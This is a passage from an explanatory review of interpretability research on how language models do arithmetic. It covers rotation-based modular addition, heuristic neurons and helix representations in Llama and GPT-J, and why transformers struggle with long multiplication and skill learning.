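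The study included two tasks where language and arithmetic were most likely to share a procedure. One was to identify which part of an expression to calculate first (in 6 + 2 * 5, it is 2 * 5). The other was to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Both involve finding structure in a string of symbols, and linguists have long pointed out the resemblance. Neither task's circuit worked well on the other task. The mismatched circuits scored 0.14 and 0.18, while the correct ones scored 0.69 and 0.57 on the same tasks.

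More surprisingly, the circuit for deciding what to calculate first was hardly more useful for doing the calculation. It scored 0.24 on sums in numerals, the same as the circuit for matching verbs to subjects. A person who works out 6 + 2 * 5 has to find the multiplication first. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models skip that step, possibly by handling several terms at once with a collection of rough rules.

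## How language models add two numbers

The idea that models calculate with a collection of rough rules comes from experiments on simpler problems, with two numbers and one operation. Researchers have mapped addition and subtraction in more detail than any other kind of reasoning in language models, so they are a good test of whether a model uses one algorithm or many rules. The column method taught in school always works. A model may have learned that method or an equally reliable one, or it may use shortcuts.

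### Rotation in small networks

The clearest case of a network learning a single method is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers as training data. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

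Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's weights and activations. The network represents a number *a* as an angle, by storing cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle between one hour and the next. It then adds the angles of the two numbers with the formulas

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

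On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The cosine formula gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the sine formula gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or two o'clock.

To pick an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The neighbours come uncomfortably close, though. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 both score 0.87. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the network gets round this by doing the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose that on another circle each hour is a turn of 150°. There 2 scores 1 again, but 1 and 3 score −0.87, so over both circles 2 has a total of 2 and its neighbours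 have 0. (The closest rivals are now 12 and 4, with a total of 1 each.)

The network that added on a 113-hour clock used five frequencies. Its accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five, and it performed slightly better when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead.

So gradient descent can find one compact procedure that covers every pair, without anyone programming it. But this network was trained only on this task, and its training penalised large weights, which gradually removed the memorised answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that small networks trained in other settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. A model that learns addition incidentally from ordinary text might well develop a messier mechanism.

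### A bag of rules in Llama 3

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four such models. They concentrated on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and gave it prompts like "226 − 68 =" to complete with a single token. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so 226 reaches the network as one symbol. To use the column method, the network would first have to learn that this symbol stands for the digits 2, 2 and 6.

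Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit by patching in activations from other problems, such as 21 + 17. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the plus sign to the last position, and from about halfway up the 32 layers, neurons at that position build up the answer. To check the circuit, they replaced the activations of all other components with averages. The full model gives the correct answer a higher score than a model with every component averaged does, and the circuit kept 96% of that difference, a faithfulness of 0.96. It also worked with only about 200 neurons in each of the upper layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons.

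Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can name. One fires for additions with a result between 240 and 270, and raises the scores of numbers around 255. Another fires when one of the numbers leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. A third fires for subtractions in which the two numbers are equal, and raises the score of 0. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to match neurons to such rules. For a rule that covers 500 problems, the program takes the 500 problems that activate the neuron most strongly and counts how many the rule covers. If the rule covers more than 60% of them, the neuron matches the rule. Of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule. The 60% threshold is fairly loose, so the rules describe the neurons only approximately.

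For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers, and 158 ends up with the highest total. A made-up example shows how such vague rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results from 130 to 160, and a third responds to the final digits 6 and 8 by raising the score of every number that ends in 8. Only the numbers from 150 to 160 get a boost from both ranges, and 158 is the only one of them that ends in 8. The range neurons depend only on the rough size of the two numbers and the third only on their last digits, so the network doesn't have to borrow a ten.

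Two ablation experiments support this picture. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons matching a particular rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. In the other, they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to each problem in turn. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. Several unrelated rules contribute to each answer, which would explain why the model could still solve most problems after losing a single rule.

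On numbers up to 300, Llama-3-8B gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, whereas the column method would get them all right. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it failed, to test whether it fails when too few rules cover a problem. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the failed problems, but those neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer, either because some did not fire when their rule applied or because they raised that answer only weakly. The difference and the sample are both small, but the result fits a system that combines many small contributions, which sometimes add up to a wrong answer.

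Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B got 97% of additions right, while Pythia-6.9B, an older model of similar size, got only 30% right on the same kind of test. Both models are transformers that learned by predicting text, and both rely on a bag of rules. The higher score therefore did not require abandoning the bag of rules, which gives some reason to doubt the team's suggestion that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture.

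### Numbers on a helix

Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about much the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers, each from 0 to 99, and found that the models store a number *a* approximately as nine quantities. One is proportional to *a* itself, and the other eight are a cosine and a sine for each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number 37, for example, is halfway round the 2-circle, as all odd numbers are, seven tenths of the way round the 10-circle and a little over a third of the way round the 100-circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

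Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by replacing its activations for a number with values computed from the formula. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21. The real activations raised it by 8.34, and a standard statistical summary that, like the formula, used nine quantities raised it by 6.13.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J then adds by rotation, as the small network does. Attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that into a token. About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described the input to each of these neurons as a mixture of waves. When the model ran on the described inputs instead of the real ones, it kept about 75% of its performance.

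A number line alone does not explain how accurately GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the model's number representations. The fit was very good (*R*² = 0.997), but adding along the line would have given the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time. To tell 57 from 58 on a line, a network needs to place both very precisely, whereas on the 2-circle they are at opposite ends.

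Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the network has helices for *a* and *b*, and later a helix for *a* + *b*, but they could not isolate the operation that turns the first two into the third, which is the most important step in the argument. They suspect it uses the angle formulas. They also found that the helix for the sum accounts for less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, by far the best of the three models at addition, and suggest that rotation could be one of several methods.

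### Two descriptions of the same neurons

These accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires whenever the answer ends in 3 follows a digit rule in Nikankin's scheme and a wave that repeats every 10 numbers in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. A neuron that seems to follow a range rule may also be following a wave. If the wave repeats every 100 numbers and peaks at 65, it stays above 80% of its maximum only from about 55 to 75, so the neuron looks like a detector for results in that range.

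Some of Nikankin's rules are harder to reconcile with the clock account. For instance, Llama-3-8B has a subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8, but none of the four circles repeats every 8 numbers. The two accounts disagree more about how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules that each contribute separately. In the clock account, the neurons for one circle work together, and their combined output gives the right position on it even though no single neuron's output does.

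GPT-J's mistakes fit the clock and the bag of heuristics equally well. When it gives a wrong number, that number is ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. The clock would explain this because numbers ten apart sit at the same point on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, so only the 100-circle and the line can separate them. A bag with reliable rules for last digits and vague rules for ranges would make the same mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry. If it were, the answers that were ten too low would have come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, and they didn't.

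Circles in a model's number representations are not good evidence of a clock either. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in word representations that predate the transformer, and in a count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's, but a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's representations no better than chance. For the transformer, the same classifier scored 85 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 100. Evidence that a model *uses* its circles therefore has to come from interventions like Kantamneni and Tegmark's.

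Fu and colleagues also suggest why clocks develop. If each number in 412,786 + 105,547 is split into two three-digit tokens, the last tokens add up to 1,333, so the last token of the answer has to be 333, the remainder after division by 1,000. This is modular addition, and networks that Fu and colleagues trained from scratch on such sums developed circular representations. When every number was a single token, the result depended on the details of training.

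None of this looks like the column method, which produces the answer one digit at a time. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained simple classifiers to read information from each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The classifiers could read the carries and the whole sum by about layer 19, but they could not reliably read the separate digits of the answer until somewhere between layers 25 and 28. The column method would produce the digits before the whole sum. This is only moderate evidence, because the network may not use the information that a classifier can read.

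A model could also have both rough rules and an exact method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about a related task, and adds that researchers define "heuristic" in different ways, some by what a neuron responds to and others by comparison with the correct rule for the task. For addition, it seems most likely that the bag of rules fairly describes the individual parts and that rotation describes the way many of them fit together. To show that, someone would need to find the neurons for each circle in one model and watch them produce a sum.

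### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did much of this for Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that don't look like sums. They asked it what month comes six months after August, what day comes three days after Friday, or what the time will be four hours after 13:00. There are twelve months, and earlier research had shown that models arrange them in a circle. The network could therefore treat the months like a 12-hour clock, starting at August and rotating by six places, as in the worked example above.

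The network instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues established this by patching in both directions. When they ran the model on "6 + 8 =" and copied the part of its state that carries the sum into a question about months, the model answered "February". Over all such trials, it gave the expected month about as often as it normally answers months questions correctly. When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, it answered 14. Over all months questions, it gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting some strange cases in which the answer was 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. The copied states also differed between 9 and 21, although both mean September. They would have been the same if the model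 represented numbers only by their position in a cycle of 12.

They then found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, that do most of the adding. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Of the 28 neurons, 16 also met the researchers' threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours.

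The neurons fall into clusters, one for each circle, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons in the period-5 cluster point in various directions, and their sum points to the position for 22. The period-2 cluster has one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. Switching off just those two neurons made the model less certain and moved some of the probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This looks much like the clock method, with parts that Nikankin and colleagues would recognise as rules about remainders.

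The study also partly explains the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In Llama models, each neuron multiplies two quantities. On the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a quantity that depends on the starting point (say, whether the hour is a multiple of five) by one that depends on how far to count. The angle formulas consist of products of this kind. On plain sums, however, both quantities depend on both numbers, so the match with the formulas is less clear.

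Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards, not on ones like "four months before July". They don't know how the network gets from 14 to February. They also had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal to steer the model towards a chosen answer by moving its position on the circles, which suggests other parts of the network also influence the result.

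Still, this is a good example of a shared part. When the count was no longer than one cycle, the model answered 82% of the questions about months correctly, and most errors on the three kinds of question came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. It also failed on some longer counts, such as twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state from such failed questions into an addition problem, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. So it had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month. It also could not do modular arithmetic when asked explicitly, with a modulus of 7, 12 or 24. Apparently it has learned to convert sums into months and weekdays without learning the general operation behind both.

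### The same sum in words

If a model has one set of neurons for adding, it should make little difference whether a sum is written as "44 + 22" or "forty-four plus twenty-two". *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, on 2,000 additions and subtractions. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and was written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The paper measured overlap between circuits in the same way as Han and colleagues, using the top 1% of units in each circuit.

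| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 6.9% |

The models mostly could not add Italian number words such as *quarantaquattro* and *ventidue*, which someone who speaks Italian and can add 44 and 22 can do. Models whose circuit for a language's number words overlapped more with their circuit for numerals tended to add those words more accurately. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant.

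With only 13 models, these correlations are rough, and a model trained on more Spanish might have both a higher overlap and a higher accuracy. The results for individual problems are more convincing because they compare problems within the same model. When a model barely used its numeral circuit on a problem in words, its answer was almost always wrong. Its answers were more likely to be right when it used the circuit heavily, but they were still often wrong. This is what we would expect if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. However, the model's uncertainty about the next token predicted success at least as well as its use of the circuit did.

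In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found a compact set of neurons that three Llama models use for equations, word problems and Python code. These neurons follow the same kinds of rules in each format. The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. They conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of separate circuits.

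That seems right, but the transplant is weaker evidence than the 97% figure suggests. These neurons are in the upper layers, where the activations from the successful run already contain the answer. The experiment shows that the last few layers can output the answer in either format, but not that the model could have reached those activations by itself from the version it failed on. Given this and de Varda and colleagues' results, the most likely explanation is that the adding neurons are available in every format but don't always receive the numbers in a form they can use.

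A model can reuse an adding procedure widely and still be brittle because each kind of input needs its own conversion. Several tasks share the adding neurons, but the model must first turn "August" or *quarantaquattro* into a position on the circles, and for months and weekdays it must also turn the result back. It learns these conversions separately and gets much more practice at some than at others. A long Italian number word probably reaches the network in several fragments, and a model trained mostly on English has seldom had to assemble one to add it. In the terms used earlier, a model that hardly uses its numeral circuit on a sum in words is showing a selection failure, but the cause may be a learning failure in the conversion step. A patchwork should fail in this way, where one procedure passes its result to another. Nothing in these experiments suggests an expressive limit, since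 the same networks do the same sums in numerals.

The language models that did sums in these studies are all open models with at most 70 billion weights, and they had to answer without a chain of thought. Excluding the chain of thought makes the circuits much easier to find, but it also prevents a model from taking the obvious step of rewriting *quarantaquattro più ventidue* as 44 + 22, which could let it add in the format most common in its training data.

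## Why models failed at long multiplication

Rough rules are often enough for addition, but language models that relied on them did much worse at multiplying long numbers. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then one of the best models, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but almost never got the right answer when both numbers had four digits. Fine-tuning GPT-3, an older model, on solved multiplication problems helped with numbers of the lengths it had trained on, but hardly at all with longer ones.

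Dziri and colleagues suspected that the models were matching patterns instead of working through a method. They represented each multiplication as a network of small steps and counted how often the steps in each test problem had occurred in the training data. Steps behind correct answers had occurred significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a pupil halfway through learning a proper method would also do best on the steps they had practised most.

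Newer models could soon multiply longer numbers. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still attributes the failures to pattern matching, and adds that models have particular trouble with the middle digits of a product.

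### What the middle digits depend on

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 68 has *a₀* = 8 and *a₁* = 6. To find digit *k* of the product, add up every partial product *aᵢbⱼ* whose positions sum to *k*, and then add the carry *rₖ₋₁* from the column before:

*tₖ* = (sum of all *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*) + *rₖ₋₁*

The last digit of the total *tₖ* is the digit to write down, and whatever stands in front of it is the next carry. For 68 × 57, the columns are:

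| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 7 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 82 | 5 | 87 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 8 | 38 | 8 |
| 3 | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The product is 3,876. Its units digit depends on only two of the four digits in the question, but its tens digit depends on all four.

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 partial products. The fourth digit of the answer from the right is the first to depend on all eight digits of the factors, and carries make the digits further left depend on all eight too. The leading digit is still fairly easy to estimate, because the last digits of the factors rarely change it. The middle digits can't be estimated this way, and their columns have the most partial products to add.

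### One design, two kinds of training

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two small transformers of the same design, each with two layers and four attention heads. Both started from random weights and trained on the same 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, about one in a thousand of all such pairs. The researchers wrote every number backwards, units first.

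One network had ordinary training on questions and answers alone. The other learned through internalised chain of thought, a method Deng and colleagues had introduced earlier. Its training examples at first included written steps, which for 12 × 34 would be 48 + 360 and the running total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. At each stage the network had to do slightly more of the calculation inside its layers, guided by any steps that remained.

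The network that had practised with written steps got 100% of 1,000 new products right without writing any steps. The network with ordinary training got less than 1% right, and so did a 12-layer network trained the same way. The smaller of these two got about 81% of individual digits right, so a typical answer had one or two wrong digits. Its digit accuracy didn't improve even after 60 passes through the data.

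Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network multiplies. In the first layer, each attention head looks at a pair of digits, usually one from each factor, and stores information about the pair at its current position in the text. The second layer collects what it needs from those positions. To write the third digit from the right, for example, the network needs *a₂b₀*, *a₁b₁* and *a₀b₂*, as well as three smaller products for the carry. When it reads *b₂*, one first-layer head looks at *a₁* and *b₁* while another looks at *a₀* and *b₂*. Later, when the network has to write the digit, a second-layer head looks back at the position of *b₂*, where information about both pairs is waiting. Drawn as a diagram, these links form a tree with the answer digit at the top and pairs of digits at the bottom. (The network represents the digits themselves as waves, much as larger models do for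 addition.)

The researchers also changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The successful network showed the dependencies that the formula requires. In the other network, some digits that should have affected the middle of the answer had little influence on it. A simple readout also recovered the column totals *tₖ* much more accurately from the successful network. The evidence for the tree is less direct, because it comes mainly from what the heads attend to, and a head can attend to something that the network does not use.

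### How ordinary training gets stuck

With ordinary training, the network learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one almost immediately, and the third digit from the right some time later, but it never learned the other four. By then those four were the only source of error, so every further adjustment to the weights was aimed at reducing their error, yet it stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a much better setting exists.

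A likely reason is that learning half of the method barely improves the answers. If a column contains four partial products and the network has found three of them, the last digit of the total is still nearly a guess. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and hardly any are available until the network has learned the whole method. The earlier example of counting ones at hidden positions in a string of bits has the same problem.

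To test this diagnosis, the researchers gave the network a second task during ordinary training. At each digit of the answer, two heads in the second layer also had to predict the column total, which for 68 × 57 would be 56, 87, 38 and 3. The same two-layer design then reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. Presumably the extra task works because it gives partial credit. A guess of 80 is much closer to 87 than a guess of 40, so each partial product the network includes now reduces the error.

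Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this fix is specific to their task. Someone had to know the formula to choose the column total as the prediction target, and for most kinds of reasoning nobody can write down the useful intermediate quantities in advance.

### How far the result reaches

The network that failed at long multiplication had the same architecture as the one that succeeded, so the architecture could represent a solution, but the failed network didn't learn it. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a news article on the study, instead attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that lets a model store and retrieve intermediate information.

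This doesn't mean that ordinary training always fails or that bigger models never help. The 12-layer network shows only that adding layers is not enough when the training data stay the same. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% through fine-tuning. They present this as a plateau, but it is far above 1%. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 large models multiply four-digit numbers with no written steps. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, and the others ranged from 31.5% to 96%.

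How large models manage this is less clear, but the mistakes of small ones offer some hints. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models nearly 17,000 products to answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model apparently tracks the rough size of the answer, and whether a digit is odd or even, separately from the exact digit. This resembles the mixture of rules and circles that researchers found in addition. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it may reflect how Alibaba trains Qwen more than how transformers work.

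### Multiplication on a grid

Bai and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of long-range dependency, because each middle digit depends on digits far away in the text. Wei replied in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (March 2026) that this dependency comes from writing the numbers in a row and having the network process the whole row at once. When a child does long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

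Wei's system works on binary numbers. A program first fills a grid with the digit products, putting *aᵢbⱼ* in row *i* and column *j*. At each step, values outside the first column move diagonally towards it, and the first column adds up what arrives and passes carries to the next row. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with four 1s. After one step, the first column contains 1, 2, 1, 0. The 2 becomes 0 with a carry of 1 to the next row, giving 1, 0, 2, 0. One more carry gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary.

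A neural cellular automaton learned these steps with 321 weights. This small network updates every cell by the same rule, based only on the cell and its eight neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it correctly multiplied every pair that Wei tried, up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits), which is 683 times the longest length in training. Five other networks, three of them transformers, learned to predict single steps perfectly on the same grid. Their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the steps on grids larger than those in training.

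This is a very clear case of length generalisation, but the setup made the task much easier. The program had already multiplied the digits, so the network only had to move, add and carry. The network was trained on the correct next state at every step, and the program rounded the network's outputs to whole numbers so that small errors could not build up. All the tests were in binary.

Wei also spreads the dependency over many small steps rather than removing it. Information still has to travel from one end of a 4,096-bit number to the other, which takes 4,106 steps. The transformer that Bai and colleagues studied has only two layers in which to combine distant digits each time it writes a digit. Formal limits exist on what a fixed number of layers can do, but they did not stop this network from learning four-digit products. The grid layout is also not enough by itself, because the transformers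 failed on the same grid.

Wei accepts that transformers can learn to multiply numbers of a fixed length, and cites a 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%. Techniques for improving accuracy include writing the answer backwards, adding layers and starting with shorter problems. Wei says that getting transformers to apply the method to longer numbers remains unsolved.

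### Long products with written steps

A chain of thought lets a transformer carry out more steps than its layers allow. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without one did very poorly at multiplication, and that reasoning models did better but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. For long enough numbers, some intermediate steps may be unavoidable. In *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, Baliga and Kim (2026) studied transformers of fixed size whose attention heads each read a fixed number of positions, and proved that their chain of thought must grow in proportion to the length of the factors. The heads in ordinary language models can read every position, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

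Today's best models can multiply quite long numbers exactly. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (October 2026) compared models on 220 problems, which involved multiplying numbers of 2 to 20 digits or adding numbers of 10 to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, apparently without a calculator, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199 of the problems, and failed mostly because they used up their 32,768 tokens.

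Progress over the past year is harder to measure. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, marked every model wrong on a product of two nine-digit numbers in May 2025, but a rounding error had made the expected answer wrong, so a correct answer would also have failed. In June 2026, three models solved the problem five times out of five.

Much of the improvement seems to come from models writing out more of their working. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) found that several models, including GPT-5.4, dropped to about 50% accuracy around four-digit products. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on products of up to about five digits by five, and began to make them only near ten by ten. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models.

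Balter and colleagues also tried to find out which method models tend to use, by measuring how readily two Qwen models would continue a problem with the opening of each kind of explanation. Both favoured splitting a factor into parts (47 × 36 as 40 × 36 plus 7 × 36) over working column by column or rounding and correcting. When the researchers trained the smaller model to use a single method, its answers changed from right to wrong in 113 of 432 comparisons and from wrong to right in one. They infer that the model has a well-tuned mechanism for choosing between methods, as the patchwork view would predict. However, training on the format of such explanations, with no particular method, also did much more harm than good, so the damage may have little to do with the choice of method.

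Changing the number base is a better test of whether models have learned multiplication in general. Long multiplication works the same way in base 7 as in base 10, except that you carry at seven instead of ten and the times table is smaller. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models problems with numbers of 1 to 10 digits and allowed 32 attempts at each. The models eventually solved every base-10 addition, but left an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplications unsolved. This suggests that their skill depends heavily on practice with decimal numbers. They may still have the general method, since most people would also be slow and careless in base 7, and the limit of 10,240 tokens probably cut some attempts short.

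The best models' remaining mistakes on very long calculations look like execution errors, and one way to prevent those is to limit the model's input at each step. In Mohsenvand's system, a small Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights is given a view of three worksheet cells at a time and writes a digit, a carry and the next operation, while an ordinary program tracks its position. Training raised the number of views the model handled correctly from 12 of the 2,446 possible to all of them, and it then solved all 220 problems in the comparison. Because no step depends on anything outside its view, checking those 2,446 cases guarantees that the model's part of a calculation of any length is correct. Mohsenvand also proves that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee in general if the model can read earlier steps, as it can in a chain of thought.

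## Learning skills one at a time and combining them

Mohsenvand could list the views of the small worksheet model, but nobody can list the skills that ordinary text requires. If missing skills explain many reasoning failures, it would help to know in what order a model learns skills and whether it can combine two skills it has only learned separately.

### The most used skills come first

As developers enlarge language models and train them on more text, their average prediction error falls smoothly, yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered one explanation for both. It amounts to a mathematical version of the patchwork view, and they compare it to Minsky's *Society of Mind*. They assume that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which a model either has or lacks, and that a well-trained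 model learns the most useful units first. They also assume that the use of these units follows a power law, in which the *k*-th most used unit helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*ᵅ⁺¹, where α is a positive number that depends on the data.

Suppose each token depends on a single skill, and every skill lowers the error on its tokens by the same amount. A model that has the first *n* skills still makes avoidable errors on tokens that need the later ones. The share of such tokens is proportional to

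1/(*n* + 1)ᵅ⁺¹ + 1/(*n* + 2)ᵅ⁺¹ + … ≈ 1/(α*n*ᵅ)

so the remaining loss, meaning the prediction error that more skills could still remove, falls as *n*⁻ᵅ.

With α = 0.5, about 7.6% of tokens still need a missing skill once a model has learned 100 skills, and about 0.77% do once it has learned 10,000. A hundredfold increase in skills cuts the remaining loss tenfold, because the square root of 100 is 10.

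A model learns the rarest skills last. If it must see some fixed number of examples to learn any skill, the 100th skill takes 1,000 times as much text as the first (100 to the power 1.5), and the 10,000th takes a million times as much. The 10,000th skill helps on only about one token in 2.6 million, so a model without it has almost the same average error as a model with it. But anyone who asks a question that depends on that skill will get a bad answer. A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still lack many skills. Some of these may seem easy to people, who seldom write down what everyone already knows how to do.

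In real text, α seems to be much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 on six models from the Pythia family. At that value, learning a hundred times as many skills removes only about a third of the remaining loss, which implies a very long tail of rarely used skills.

### Whether skills come in units

The theory works well on data built to satisfy it. Michaud and colleagues made 500 versions of the earlier problem, in which a network has to tell whether the number of ones at hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. They included some versions in the training data far more often than others. A network did no better than guessing on each version until it had enough neurons or examples, and then learned it fairly abruptly. It learned the common versions first. The average error over all 500 versions fell smoothly.

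The evidence from language models is more mixed. On a few tokens, the Pythia models' error dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They concede that treating learning as a smooth process might be simpler, and they say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also had only one training run for each model size, so some of the sudden drops may be noise.

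They also looked for the units directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, they computed how each weight would have to change to improve the prediction, and grouped tokens that called for similar changes. Many groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If skills follow the power law, the sizes of the groups should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but would also be compatible with many other theories.

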